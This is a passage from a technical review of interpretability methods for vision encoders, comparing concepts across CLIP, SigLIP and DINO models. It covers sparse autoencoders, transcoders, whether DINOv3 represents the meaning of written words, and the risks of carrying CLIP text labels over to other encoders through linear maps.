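The separate SAEs also explained somewhat more of the variance, about 80% for DINOv2 and 70% each for SigLIP and the supervised ViT. The shared dictionary explains roughly ten percentage points less for SigLIP and the supervised ViT, but only about three less for DINOv2. Some of the variance it misses could come from content that only one model represents.

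There is independent reason to be careful with features that researchers name by eye. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained three types of SAE on the patch tokens of the same three kinds of encoder. They tested how well a verbal description predicts when a feature is active:

1. Cut pictures into a 4 × 4 grid and have a multimodal model caption each square.
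2. Show a language model the captions and the feature's activations for five pictures, and ask it what concept they share.
3. Give a language model this description and the captions of ten other pictures, and ask it to predict the activation in each square.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Which encoder had the most describable features depended on the type of SAE. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, SigLIP scored highest with a plain SAE, at 0.35 against 0.28 for DINOv2. DINOv2 scored highest with a matching pursuit SAE, at 0.43 against 0.32 for SigLIP. All three encoders scored lowest, at 0.05 to 0.08, with the type that keeps the $K$ largest activations. Thasarathan and colleagues also use this type, but the low scores may not apply to their SAE, because Chiaburu and colleagues let about a fifth of all features be active at once, which is a lot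 for an SAE.

The score also depends on captions that describe the texture, shapes and colours in a small square. A feature for the top faces of boxes could score badly even if it were perfectly consistent, because the captions might not mention which way a surface faces. Chiaburu and colleagues found that their score did not correlate strongly with any of the standard measures of SAE quality, including one designed to test whether a feature responds to a single concept. People's judgements agreed with the language model's to some extent (a correlation of 0.62), but this result comes from only 14 pictures and two features, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

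However, SAE features are far from arbitrary. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, 2025) trained an SAE on the class token at each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model. They looked for features that are active on all the ImageNet categories below some general term in WordNet, and on no others. Of about 490,000 SAE features, only 479, or about one in a thousand, matched a term almost perfectly. But that was about 80 times as many as in an equal number of random directions, which had 6 matches, and none of DINOv2's 61,440 original neurons matched.

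Two of the categories were whales and woodwind instruments, so DINOv2 can have a feature for a group of instruments even though it was trained without captions. SigLIP's music feature presumably differs in that it also covers the notes. Mapping the label "music" from SigLIP to DINOv2 might then assign it to the woodwinds and leave out the notes.

### Predicting one model's concepts from another's activations

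A shared dictionary finds concepts and matches them across models in one training run. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) separates the two tasks with a method called RSVC. RSVC first writes one model's activations as sums of a few directions, which gives ten concepts per object category, such as the tail of a blue jay. It then trains a linear regression to predict the strength of each concept from the other model's activations. The similarity score is the correlation between predicted and actual strength. This comes close to directly testing whether the other model has a counterpart to each concept, and no loss pushes the two models toward the same concepts.

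The team checked the method on two small networks trained to differ in a known way. Both were trained on photographs of birds, some with a pink square added. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of one species, the common eider, and so helped to identify it. For the other, it appeared on half of the pictures of every species, so it was useless for telling them apart. The first network developed a concept for the pink square. When the team predicted that concept from the second network's activations, the prediction's similarity to the original was about zero. Similarity on two other concepts remained high.

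A concept with a low score may not affect the classifications of the model that has it. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore replaced the concept's true strength with the strength predicted from the other model and checked whether the first model's classifications changed. For important concepts, worse predictions changed more classifications.

One of their examples shows why a feature's top-activating pictures can be misleading. A ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. Predictions of this concept from a small vision transformer were too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures of people beside gym equipment. A concept can have the same top ten pictures in two models but activate differently on the rest, so the team also displays the pictures with the largest errors in each direction. Comparing SigLIP with DINOv2's feature for converging lines in the same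 way might show whether SigLIP responds to something related, such as corridors.

Kondapaneni and colleagues made four comparisons between models, none of them between a language-supervised encoder and a self-supervised one. The closest was between DINO and MAE, which are both self-supervised. The other three comparisons each turned up several important concepts that one model used and the other predicted poorly, but this one did not. However, the team had first trained both models further to classify the same birds, which may have made them more alike.

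### Groups of pictures that only one model forms

A dictionary can miss a difference even when it is fitted to each model separately. A second paper by Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025), compared two versions of a small network that reads handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s. One was 94% accurate and the other, after more training, 98%. Several standard methods, including an SAE, failed to explain the difference. One method produced almost the same concepts for both versions. The versions differed mainly on ambiguous digits, which activated the concepts too weakly to appear among their top-activating pictures.

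Their alternative, RDX, compares how two models arrange the same pictures:

1. For each picture, rank all the others by distance, separately in models $A$ and $B$. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the ranks of some other picture.
2. Compute a difference score that gives more weight to close neighbours:

$$g = \tanh\left(\gamma \, \frac{r_A - r_B}{\min(r_A, r_B)}\right)$$

3. Find clusters of pictures whose scores with one another are strongly negative, which means that they are close together in $A$ but not in $B$.

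If a picture is the nearest neighbour in $A$ and ranks 101st in $B$, the fraction is −100. If it ranks 500th in $A$ and 600th in $B$, the fraction is only −0.2, although the ranks differ by 100 in both cases. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly the score levels off. Using ranks also removes the need for fixed cosine thresholds like those used in the search for CLIP-blind pairs.

Before comparing two models, RDX can also fit a linear map that makes one model's arrangement as similar as possible to the other's, which helps distinguish types of disagreement. If a group appears in $B$ after the map, $B$ contained the information but gave it less weight. If the group is still missing, the difference is probably more than one of weighting, although a non-linear map might remove it.

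RDX found more differences than the dictionary methods in all of the team's tests. But the team's score is the share of picture pairs in the displayed groups that are closer in one model than in the other, and RDX selects pairs for this property. The tests with a known answer are better evidence. For example, when the team removed the concept "spotted wing" from a model of bird species, RDX displayed groups in which the altered model mixed spotted and plain wings, while the dictionary method's groups were unrelated to spots.

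The team compared DINO and DINOv2 on photographs of primates. Even after the linear map, only DINOv2 had separate groups for tan gibbons and for gibbons with white fur on their chins. A model trained without captions can therefore have concepts that another such model lacks, and a feature found only in DINOv2 isn't necessarily shared by self-supervised encoders in general.

The team did not apply RDX to CLIP and DINO, which would be a natural next step. The method needs no training, but it stores a distance for every pair of pictures, and the team used it on sets of about 5,000. It also splits gradual properties such as roundness into several groups. Depth and slope are gradual too, so RDX may suit the geometric features less well than fur patterns. *Representational Difference Distillation* (2026) later used the same difference score as a training signal when one model learns from another.

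### Concept circuits in CLIP and DINO

The methods so far compare single layers. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, compared how features in different layers connect within CLIP, the original DINO and a supervised ViT. They used *cross-layer transcoders*. Like an SAE, a transcoder expresses activations through a few active features, but its features predict what the network computes in the same layer and later ones. The strength of the connection from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

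$$w_{s \to t} = P(s \text{ and } t \text{ both active}) \times (d_s \cdot e_t)$$

where $d_s$ is the direction that $s$ adds to the network's activations, summed over the layers between the two features, and $e_t$ is the direction to which $t$ responds. A feature for fur might connect strongly to one for four-legged animals, and that one to "dog".

In CLIP, the strong connections were mostly among the deep layers. In DINO, they ran mainly between the shallow and middle layers, and in the supervised ViT, between neighbouring layers. Chen, Li and Peng conclude that CLIP relies mostly on high-level concepts and DINO focuses on low-level ones such as colours and textures. Their conclusion fits the example pairs that Liu and colleagues found with CLIP and DINO models trained on the same pictures.

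To test whether the connections matter, the team chose 50 ImageNet categories and, for each one, set the ten most strongly connected features to their average activation.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Ten random features replaced (%) | Ten most connected features replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60 | 66 | 22 |
| DINO | 76 | 73 | 62 |
| Supervised ViT | 70 | 66 | 44 |

Compared with replacing random features, this lowered CLIP's score by 44 percentage points and DINO's by only 11. The method therefore seems to capture much less of what DINO uses to recognise objects, or DINO spreads that information over more features. The team also chose the transcoder's settings on a CLIP model and used them for all three models, which may put DINO at a disadvantage. Transcoders reproduce only part of each layer and largely leave out attention, which moves information between patches and probably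 matters a good deal for features like converging lines.

The comparison with the other models adds up connections by layer and doesn't match individual features, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular CLIP concept has a counterpart in DINO. But it does give a reason to search earlier layers as well as the final one. If DINO combines colours and textures mainly in its first half, some of the features involved may no longer be separate directions by the end of the network.

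## Written words in self-supervised models: from DINOv2 to DINOv3

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a dictionary on three models and found a feature that fired on star shapes and on the word "star", but only in SigLIP. Other work from 2025 also suggested that DINOv2 doesn't represent what written words mean. The largest DINOv3 models do represent the meaning of at least some kinds of words, although they too were trained without captions.

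### Overlaid words in DINOv2

Wang and Ma (2025) built a dataset of word pairs in *Textural or Textual* that separates meaning from spelling. Some pairs are synonyms that look different, and others look alike but differ in meaning. In the vision-language models they examined, much of the improvement in the later layers came from telling spellings apart, and clear separation by meaning appeared only in the final block. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) also report in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* that the meaning of an overlaid word had no effect on DINOv2's predictions.

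Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, compared how CLIP and DINOv2 group pictures. They wrote text labels across pictures from ten ImageNet categories, then searched for groups that only one of the encoders forms. For $n$ pictures, they put the similarity of every pair into a table $K$ for each encoder and computed

$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{n}\left(K_{\text{CLIP}} - K_{\text{DINOv2}}\right)$$

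The eigenvectors of $\Lambda$ with the largest eigenvalues identify groups of pictures that are similar in CLIP but not in DINOv2. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pictures carry the word "tractor". If every pair of these has a similarity of 1 in CLIP and 0 in DINOv2, and the encoders agree on all other pairs, the word produces an eigenvalue of 99/1,000, or about 0.1. Subtracting CLIP's table from DINOv2's instead finds the groups that only DINOv2 forms.

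CLIP's four strongest groups matched the words overlaid on the photographs, while DINOv2's matched what the photographs showed. After Jalali and colleagues retrained CLIP to reduce its largest difference from DINOv2, CLIP also grouped these photographs by content.

This shows that the words matter much less to DINOv2's grouping than to CLIP's. DINOv2 may still encode the words, because the method displays only the largest disagreements. On photographs of dogs, for instance, DINOv2's main groups followed the breed and CLIP's followed the dogs' gestures, but CLIP certainly encodes something about breeds. An overlaid word is also a small part of a photograph, so the grouping by object could easily hide a weak grouping by word.

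There was one sign that DINOv3 might represent text in more detail. *Large vision models can solve mental rotation problems* (Mason and colleagues, 2026), which Gjølbye and colleagues cite, found that DINOv3's representations distinguish rotated text from mirrored text. Making this distinction requires information about the shape of the letters, but not about what they spell.

### Isolating the representation of a word

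Gjølbye and colleagues removed the influence of the photograph by subtraction. They call the result a *word direction*. For the word "tiger", the procedure goes like this:

1. Take 96 ImageNet photographs that contain no visible text, and fix a font, size, colour and position for the lettering on each.
2. Write "tiger" on every photograph and compute the encoder's class token.
3. Make a control version of each picture, with a scrambled patch in place of the letters. The patch has the same position and colour and a similar mix of fine and coarse detail, but it isn't legible.
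4. Subtract the control's class token from that of the picture with the word, and average the differences over the 96 photographs.
5. Subtract the average result for the whole vocabulary.

If $f$ is the encoder, $x_s \oplus w$ is photograph $s$ with word $w$ on it and $x_s \oplus \tilde{w}_s$ is its control, the word direction is

$$\tau_w = \hat{\tau}_w - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \hat{\tau}_v, \qquad \hat{\tau}_w = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{s=1}^{96}\left[f(x_s \oplus w) - f(x_s \oplus \tilde{w}_s)\right]$$

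where $V$ is the vocabulary. The last step removes whatever all words have in common. In the largest DINOv2 model, DINOv2-G, this common part accounts for 93% of the squared length of the differences, compared with 27% in a medium-sized CLIP, CLIP-B. DINOv2's class token therefore changes when lettering appears, but it changes in much the same way whatever the lettering spells.

The vocabulary has 1,481 lowercase words and names, plus 80 invented words. It includes 384 nouns from six categories, such as animals and food, 192 brand names from six industries, and 60 countries with their capitals. It also includes 150 sets of three, each with a word, a synonym and a lookalike that differs from the first word by one letter, such as "torch", "flashlight" and "touch".

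Related words often have similar spellings, so an encoder could group them without representing their meaning. To guard against this, Gjølbye and colleagues excluded synonyms that share a stem and checked that related words share hardly more letters than random words of the same length. They also sorted the nouns and the brands into four clusters each by spelling, with every category equally common in each cluster, so that a word's cluster doesn't indicate its category. They ran all the tests on a vision transformer with random weights as well, to measure how much of the scores came from the shapes of the words alone.

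### Capitals, brands and synonyms

The study covered eleven self-supervised encoders and two language-supervised ones. The table shows results for some of them, and for a text encoder that received the words as text. The first two columns show the average share of a word's ten nearest neighbours that belong to the same category or industry. The other columns show the share of words whose partner is among their ten nearest neighbours, out of all 1,560 other items.

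| Model | Nouns (%) | Brands (%) | Capital (%) | Synonym (%) | One-letter lookalike (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 19.4 | 18.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.3 |
| DINOv3-L | 22.3 | 23.5 | 11.7 | 1.3 | 82.0 |
| DINOv3-H | 26.9 | 35.1 | 60.0 | 6.0 | 60.7 |
| DINOv3-7B | 30.8 | 33.4 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 62.0 |
| DINOv2-G | 18.1 | 17.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 36.7 |
| Web-DINO-1B | 18.7 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 54.7 |
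| CLIP-B | 29.7 | 34.3 | 55.0 | 20.0 | 85.3 |
| SigLIP2-B | 31.8 | 29.9 | 18.3 | 6.0 | 94.7 |
| Random weights | 18.3 | 18.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-8B (text) | 71.1 | 74.3 | 96.7 | 74.0 | 24.0 |
| Guessing | 16.4 | 16.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

DINOv3-H and DINOv3-7B are about level with CLIP-B on nouns, brands and capitals. The nearest neighbours of "germany" are "berlin", "vienna" and "edelweiss" in DINOv3-H, but "meatloaf", "gatorade" and "heineken" in DINOv2-G. The two large DINOv3 models find three more capitals out of 60 than CLIP-B, which is well within the margin of error. Searching from capital to country instead lowered the DINOv3 models' scores and raised CLIP-B's.

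Synonyms are much harder for every image encoder. DINOv3-7B finds 15 out of 150 and CLIP-B 30, while the text encoder finds 111. Spelling also still outweighs meaning. The synonym is closer than the lookalike in only 14 of the 150 sets in DINOv3-H, 17 in DINOv3-7B and 13 in CLIP-B. None of the image encoders reliably places a word closer to its synonym than to its antonym. For example, "brave" is about as likely to be nearer to "cowardly" as to "bold", which suggests that the encoders group words by topic more than by meaning.

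In DINOv3-H, the offset from a country's vector to its capital's points in a fairly consistent direction, as it does in word vectors that other models learn from text. But adding the average offset to a country's vector doesn't make the capital easier to find than searching from the country's vector alone, which is already close to the capital's.

The grouping appears late in the network. In the large DINOv3 models and CLIP-B, noun categories begin to separate around the middle layers, but capitals come close to their countries only near the end. This fits Wang and Ma's finding that clear separation by meaning appears in the final block, although they used different models and measures.

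Gjølbye and colleagues also compared each word's neighbours across models. DINOv3-H and DINOv3-7B share 12% to 14% of a word's ten nearest neighbours with the text encoders. Image encoders that don't group words by meaning share at most 5%. This is still above the 0.6% expected by chance, probably because text encoders represent spelling too.

### Written names and pictures of the things they name

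A model can place the word "tiger" near "lion" without connecting it to pictures of tigers. To test for that connection, Gjølbye and colleagues computed a *visual direction* for each ImageNet category by averaging the class tokens of its photographs and subtracting the average over all 1,000 categories. They compared these visual directions with the word directions of 200 category names, without fitting a map between the two.

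| Model | Cosine, word and its category | Same, pictures without detected text | Category in top ten of 1,000 (%) | Median rank of category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-L | 0.025 | 0.023 | 12.0 | 335 |
| DINOv3-H | 0.234 | 0.230 | 64.5 | 1 |
| DINOv3-7B | 0.120 | 0.116 | 32.5 | 154 |
| DINOv2-G | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 463 |
| Web-DINO-1B | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 477 |
| CLIP-B | 0.237 | 0.233 | 85.5 | 1 |
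| SigLIP2-B | 0.184 | 0.182 | 63.0 | 2 |

In DINOv3-H, more than half of the written names are closest to the category they name. The average cosine is nearly the same as in CLIP-B, although CLIP-B matches more names to the right category.

Photographs of a thing sometimes include its name, which could produce this result even if the model did not link the word to the object itself. The team therefore recomputed the visual directions from photographs in which a text detector found no text. The cosines hardly changed (second column), which rules out most of this effect. The detector may have missed some small print, but probably not enough to explain a cosine of 0.23. The test does not cover DINOv3's training pictures, though, and the model may well have learned the link from pictures that contained both a tiger and the word.

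DINOv3-7B does only half as well as DINOv3-H here, which is odd because DINOv3-H learned from it. Gjølbye and colleagues can't explain this. The larger model, whose class token has 4,096 numbers instead of 1,280, may keep written and depicted things in partly separate directions. Fitting a linear map between its word and visual directions, and testing it on new words, would show whether the two sets of directions correspond.

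### Where the meaning could come from

DINOv3's training images come mainly from public Instagram posts, and many of them presumably contain writing. The model could learn what words mean from these images in two ways. A word may appear next to the thing it names, like "peas" on a tin. It may also appear next to other words, as on a travel poster that says "Berlin, Germany", which could help the model connect the two names even if nothing else in the picture links them.

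The synonym results hint that DINOv3 learned words partly from the objects that appear near them. Counting searches from either word of a pair, DINOv3-H found 14 synonyms for the 75 concrete words and 3 for the 75 abstract ones, while DINOv3-7B found 17 and 5. CLIP-B found 15 and 17, which fits this explanation because captions can contain words for things that can't be photographed. The numbers are small, however, and nearby objects don't explain the results for capitals, which seem more likely to depend on words that appear together.

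Training on pictures that contain writing isn't enough to produce grouping by meaning. About half of the web pictures that Fan and colleagues used to train Web-DINO contain readable text, yet Web-DINO-1B shows no such grouping. The selection of pictures could still matter, since Instagram posts may put words and things together more often than other web pictures do. The number of pictures also differs between DINOv2 and DINOv3. The names of the released DINOv3 models refer to a set of 1,689 million pictures, about twelve times DINOv2's 142 million.

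Size matters within the DINOv3 family. The three smaller models all learned from DINOv3-7B by *distillation*, which trains a small network to reproduce a large one's outputs. Their scores on capitals rise with size, from 0% to 11.7% to 60.0%. But Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't determine the result, because DINOv2-G and Web-DINO-1B have at least a billion parameters and show nothing, while DINOv3-H has fewer layers and shorter vectors than either.

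That argument is weaker than it looks, because DINOv3-H learned from a 7-billion-parameter teacher that already represented the meaning of words, so it didn't have to discover it from pictures by itself. Among the self-supervised models in the study that learned directly from pictures, DINOv3-7B is by far the largest and the only one that groups words by meaning. The results are therefore compatible with a model having to reach a certain size to discover this structure, but a smaller size to copy it. Distillation can't be the original source of the structure, since DINOv3-7B has it without being distilled.

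Gjølbye and colleagues didn't test the 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO, which would be a useful comparison. If it groups words by meaning, size is probably the main reason and Instagram pictures aren't needed. Otherwise, the cause must be DINOv3's pictures or other parts of its training.

*Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* (Park, Chun and colleagues, 2025) found that vision-language models gain the ability to read text in images abruptly and late in training, whereas their understanding of what a picture shows develops gradually from the start. Their ability to match pictures with rendered text develops even more slowly. A self-supervised model could similarly show no sign of word meaning until its training has gone far enough, though the parallel is loose because the vision-language models learned from captions.

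### Written labels on icons

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, found that DINO depends less than CLIP on text in icons. They used DINOv2-base, which showed no grouping by meaning in Gjølbye and colleagues' tests. The two studies therefore agree on DINOv2, and the icon study has no bearing on DINOv3.

Ding and colleagues studied how encoders recognise abstract concepts, such as "angry", from concrete signs, such as fire or a frowning face. They collected about 270,000 icons for 1,355 concepts and grouped the icons by whether they omit the concept's written label, consist mainly of it, or combine it with other elements. They trained a transcoder for each layer and traced the features that contribute to a concept back through the network. A language model sorted the icons' contents into perceptual attributes, objects,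 abstract ideas and text, and the researchers used these annotations to describe the features.

In CLIP, colours and simple shapes dominate the early layers, and features for objects, ideas and text become more influential in later layers. For icons that consist of a written label, CLIP uses a distinct route from shapes through text features to the concept. These routes affect the output. Adding strong noise to the features that carry half of the traced contribution cut the probability of the right concept to about a seventh, while adding it to the same number of other features had almost no effect.

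DINOv2's features progress from layer to layer much as CLIP's do, but text features are much less dominant in DINOv2 on icons with written labels. Ding and colleagues show this in charts but don't give a number. The difference is unlikely to arise because the transcoders approximate DINOv2 less accurately than CLIP. Replacing the relevant part of every layer with its transcoder preserved DINOv2's embeddings better (cosine similarity of 0.968 with the original, compared with 0.923 for CLIP).

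The comparison may also exaggerate the difference because the tracing starts from different targets in the two models. In CLIP, it starts from the match between the icon and the concept's name. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so one version of the test starts from the match between the icon and the average embedding of the concept's icons. About 97% of icons don't contain the written label, so this average probably represents mostly pictures, and a feature for the letters would contribute little to matching it. A second version builds the target from DINOv2's own features and gives a similar result, which makes the difference more credible. Neither version tests whether a text feature represents the meaning of the word or only its letters.

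### Do joint representations of words and things require captions?

DINOv3-H learned to connect a written word with the thing it names without captions, so an encoder does not need them to do this. By cosine similarity, the connection is about as close as in CLIP-B. Captions do seem to make the connection much easier to learn. CLIP-B and DINOv3-B have the same number of layers and equally long vectors, but only CLIP-B connects "tiger" with tigers.

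This result doesn't yet show that DINOv3 has anything like the Spider-Man neuron, which responds to the spider, the costume and the word, because a cosine between two averaged directions can come from many features that each contribute a little. To settle this, one could train a sparse autoencoder on DINOv3-H and check whether single features are active on both photographs of tigers and the written word "tiger".

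CLIP also combines written words, but Gjølbye and colleagues couldn't confirm that DINOv3 does. They wrote two clues on a picture, such as "input" and "sound", and tested whether each brought the picture's representation closer to that of the written word "microphone". Both clues contributed in CLIP-B, but in the large DINOv3 models only the more specific clue, here "sound", had a detectable effect. The test used twelve independent sets of clues, so it could easily have missed a weak effect.

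Training on captions afterwards affects self-supervised encoders differently. Gjølbye and colleagues trained ten of the models further on about 460,000 captions, using only pictures in which the detector found no text. With word directions estimated from four pictures instead of 96, DINOv3-H's score on synonyms rose from about 2% to 11%, or to 8% with spoken captions. It got worse at finding capitals, and the other nine models, including all three versions of DINOv2, hardly changed. The captions may have made existing knowledge in DINOv3-H easier to recover, or they may have taught it something new. For DINOv2, this small amount of training wasn't enough to connect written words with meanings, perhaps because the encoder was never shown the words in the pictures.

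So far, DINOv2 is best classed as not encoding the meaning of written words, but most of these tests look only at nearest neighbours, which can miss weak information. In a further test, the team averaged the directions of half of the nouns in each category and assigned the other nouns to the closest average. DINOv2-G got 27.1% right, compared with 16.7% for guessing and 18.2% for the network with random weights. This may reflect only spelling, because word endings differ between categories, and MAE reached up to 25.5% despite showing no other sign of encoding word meaning. On brands, DINOv2-G was close to chance.

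## Carrying text labels from CLIP to a model trained without captions

Transferring text labels from CLIP to a model trained without captions depends on a map between the two encoders' representation spaces. The transferred labels work well for common objects but are less reliable for individual features.

### Text-To-Concept

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, fitted the map with ordinary linear regression. Their method goes like this:

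1. Run the same pictures through the encoder without text, $f$, and through CLIP's image encoder, $c$. The team used ImageNet's training pictures and a medium-sized CLIP.
2. Find the matrix $W$ and offset $b$ that best predict CLIP's embedding from the other encoder's:

$$\min_{W,b} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \lVert W f(x) + b - c(x) \rVert^2$$

3. Embed each candidate name with CLIP's text encoder, averaging over phrases such as "a bad photo of the lobster".
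4. Map a new picture's vector with $W$ and $b$, and choose the name with the highest cosine similarity.

Fitting the map requires no captions or category labels. The team kept it linear because a more flexible map might change the meaning of what it maps. A deep network could learn to recognise objects by itself, whereas $W$ can only recombine numbers that the encoder already outputs.

For many pairs of encoders, the map explained more than 60% of the variance in the target encoder's embeddings. Mapping from CLIP to other encoders worked less well. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's relatively short embeddings, which give the regression fewer numbers to predict from.

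They also tried fitting the map to pick the right ImageNet category name rather than to reproduce CLIP's embedding. This raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points on tasks related to ImageNet but lowered it by 11 on unrelated ones. Fitting the map to a list of names apparently loses information needed to recognize categories outside that list.

### Where the borrowed names work

The team tested encoders trained only on ImageNet, most with about 25 million parameters. The encoders included the self-supervised DINO, MoCo and SimCLR, and several networks trained on category labels, but not DINOv2. On 17 groups of animals, such as salamanders, turtles and lizards, self-supervised vision transformers matched 85% of the pictures to the right name, compared with 6% expected from guessing.

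This result is impressive for encoders trained without labels, but the test was favourable. The map was fitted on ImageNet pictures, which include many of these animals, so it had to preserve the differences between them to predict CLIP's embeddings well.

On pictures of digits, most encoders did only slightly better than guessing, and CLIP also did poorly. The results for colour conflict. Most encoders beat CLIP at naming plain patches of colour, but that test had only 11 pictures, so each one changed the score by 9 percentage points. Another test used a network trained on category labels to detect 28 attributes in photographs from ten categories. There, the labels carried over from CLIP worked best for parts of objects and worst for colours. It probably helped that, with only ten categories, a part such as a wing nearly identifies the category.

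Moayeri and colleagues also turned vectors into words. They took the vector that an ImageNet classifier has for each category, mapped it to CLIP's space, and used the language model GPT-2 to produce a word for it. The table shows some of the results for a ResNet-50 trained on category labels and for a classifier built on DINO.

| Category | Word for ResNet-50 | Word for DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Lion | Lion | lion |
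| Tent | cave | tent |
| Computer keyboard | keyboard | computer |
| American alligator | lizard | Florida |
| iPod | Nokia | USB |
| Water tower | tower | freeway |

People judged 92% of DINO's words relevant to pictures of the category, but only 60% described the main object. Words for other things that often appear in the pictures also counted as relevant.

Moayeri and colleagues explain "freeway" as something that often appears alongside water towers and that the classifier has come to associate with them. That may be right, but the word could also come from the map or from GPT-2. The source of "Florida" is also unclear. Alligators live there, but DINO's vector may not contain anything about the place, such as swamps, and CLIP and GPT-2 may have supplied the connection instead.

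### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Later work still uses these linear maps, mostly to explain why a classifier made a particular decision. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) applies them to two DINO models and three networks trained on category labels. In one example, a classifier recognised a picture as a cat, and Text-To-Concept gave the explanation "cushions". The picture did contain cushions, but the classifier hadn't based its answer on them.

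Their alternative finds the features that contributed most to the decision and uses feature visualisation to make a synthetic picture of them. Mapping this picture to CLIP's space gave "whisker spots" for the cat. For a DINO vision transformer, the method needed a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The classifier gave its original answer for only 8% of synthetic pictures made from the transformer's neurons, compared with 89% of those made from SAE features.

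"Whisker spots" is a more useful explanation than "cushions", but the method selected it from about 130 descriptions, most of which a language model had written for the predicted category. Nearly any description from a list about cats would sound sensible. Yamauchi and colleagues also fitted the map on photographs, so it may be less accurate on synthetic pictures.

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) fitted maps between CLIP's representations and those of two networks trained on category labels, in both directions. CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions of the space, so the team first subtracted the average of each type from its embeddings. They then erased named concepts from a picture's representation and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. For some pictures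 of ships, keeping only the concept "harbour" preserved the prediction.

Erasing a concept tests whether its direction affects the classifier's output, which a cosine can't do, but it doesn't test whether the direction has the right name. If the map has attached "harbour" to a direction for open water, erasing that direction may well change the output, and the explanation will wrongly attribute the change to "harbour".

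### How a label ends up on the wrong feature

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that an encoder without text represents two independent properties, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and that CLIP represents $z_1$ and a third property, $z_3$. All three have a variance of 1. The properties $z_2$ and $z_3$ have a correlation of 0.1, and $z_1$ is unrelated to both. The least-squares map is then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

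The map carries $z_1$ over perfectly. The best prediction of $z_3$ is $0.1\,z_2$, so the map sends the direction for $z_2$, $(0, 1)$, to $(0, 0.1)$. This vector is short, but it points along CLIP's direction for $z_3$. If the name of $z_3$ also lies along that direction, its cosine similarity with the mapped feature is 1, the highest possible value, even though $z_2$ explains only $0.1^2 = 1\%$ of the variance in $z_3$.

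As an invented example, let $z_2$ be one of the features for converging lines that Thasarathan and colleagues found only in DINOv2, and let $z_3$ be "corridor" in CLIP. Converging lines appear in pictures of corridors, but also in pictures of railway tracks, motorways and rows of shelves. Suppose that both properties are normally distributed and that a picture counts as a corridor if $z_3$ is above 2, which is true of 2.3% of all pictures. Among pictures in which the line feature is two standard deviations above average, 3.5% are corridors. The label "corridor" would be wrong for more than 96% of these pictures, even with a perfect cosine.

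Tests on whole pictures would hardly reveal this problem. A picture with $z_1 = z_2 = 1$ maps to $(1, 0.1)$, which has a cosine of 0.995 with the name of $z_1$ and 0.1 with "corridor", so the classifier would name the picture correctly. The 85% accuracy on animals is therefore weak support for naming individual features. It shows that the map carries over the properties that dominate a picture, but the map may barely carry over an individual feature.

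### Checking a label

The map's overall explained variance isn't a good check on individual labels. In the example it is 50.5%, the average of 100% for $z_1$ and 1% for $z_3$. If CLIP had nine properties that map perfectly and one like $z_3$, the average would be 90.1%, but the label "corridor" would be just as wrong.

It's better to calculate the explained variance for the label itself, on pictures that weren't used to fit the map. If $t$ is the label's text embedding and $\hat{c}(x)$ is the map's prediction of CLIP's embedding, this is

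$$R_t^2 = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left[t \cdot (c(x) - \hat{c}(x))\right]}{\operatorname{Var}\left[t \cdot c(x)\right]}$$

In the example, $R_t^2$ is 1% for "corridor". Even a high value would not prove that the label belongs to the line feature, because in a real encoder, other features, such as those for doors and ceiling lights, might predict corridors. One should therefore also correlate the feature's own activation with CLIP's score for the label, which requires no map.

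A correlation can be statistically significant but too weak to justify carrying a label over. With 10,000 pictures, unrelated properties typically have a correlation of about 0.01 in either direction. A correlation of 0.1 would be ten times that and would pass almost any significance test, but the label would explain only 1% of the variance.

Another check is a round trip, which maps a feature to CLIP's space and then back with a second regression. In the example, the return map has the same form as $W$, so $z_2$ comes back as

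$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times z_2 = 0.01\, z_2$$

The direction is unchanged, so a cosine would again suggest a perfect match, but the loss of 99% of the length reveals the problem. With least-squares maps, the round trip multiplies each of the best-matched combinations of features by its squared correlation with its match in the other model. Since maps from CLIP to other encoders tend to be less accurate, the loss should be compared with the loss for a feature that surely has a counterpart, such as one for dogs.

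Held-out pictures are most useful when the feature's activity should not match the label. For "corridor", these would include railway tracks and corridors photographed facing a side wall. If the feature is active on the tracks and inactive on the side wall, the label is wrong. A random sample might contain few such pictures, and the strongest activations among indoor photographs might all be on corridors.

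Refitting the map on a different collection also helps, because the correlation between two properties depends on the pictures. If $z_2$ and $z_3$ had a correlation of −0.1 in the new collection, the cosine between the feature and "corridor" would change from 1 to −1, even though neither encoder had changed.

### CLIP labels with nothing to attach to

The same problem arises in the other direction, when someone starts from a CLIP label and looks for the matching feature in the other encoder. The score for a label $t$, apart from a constant, is

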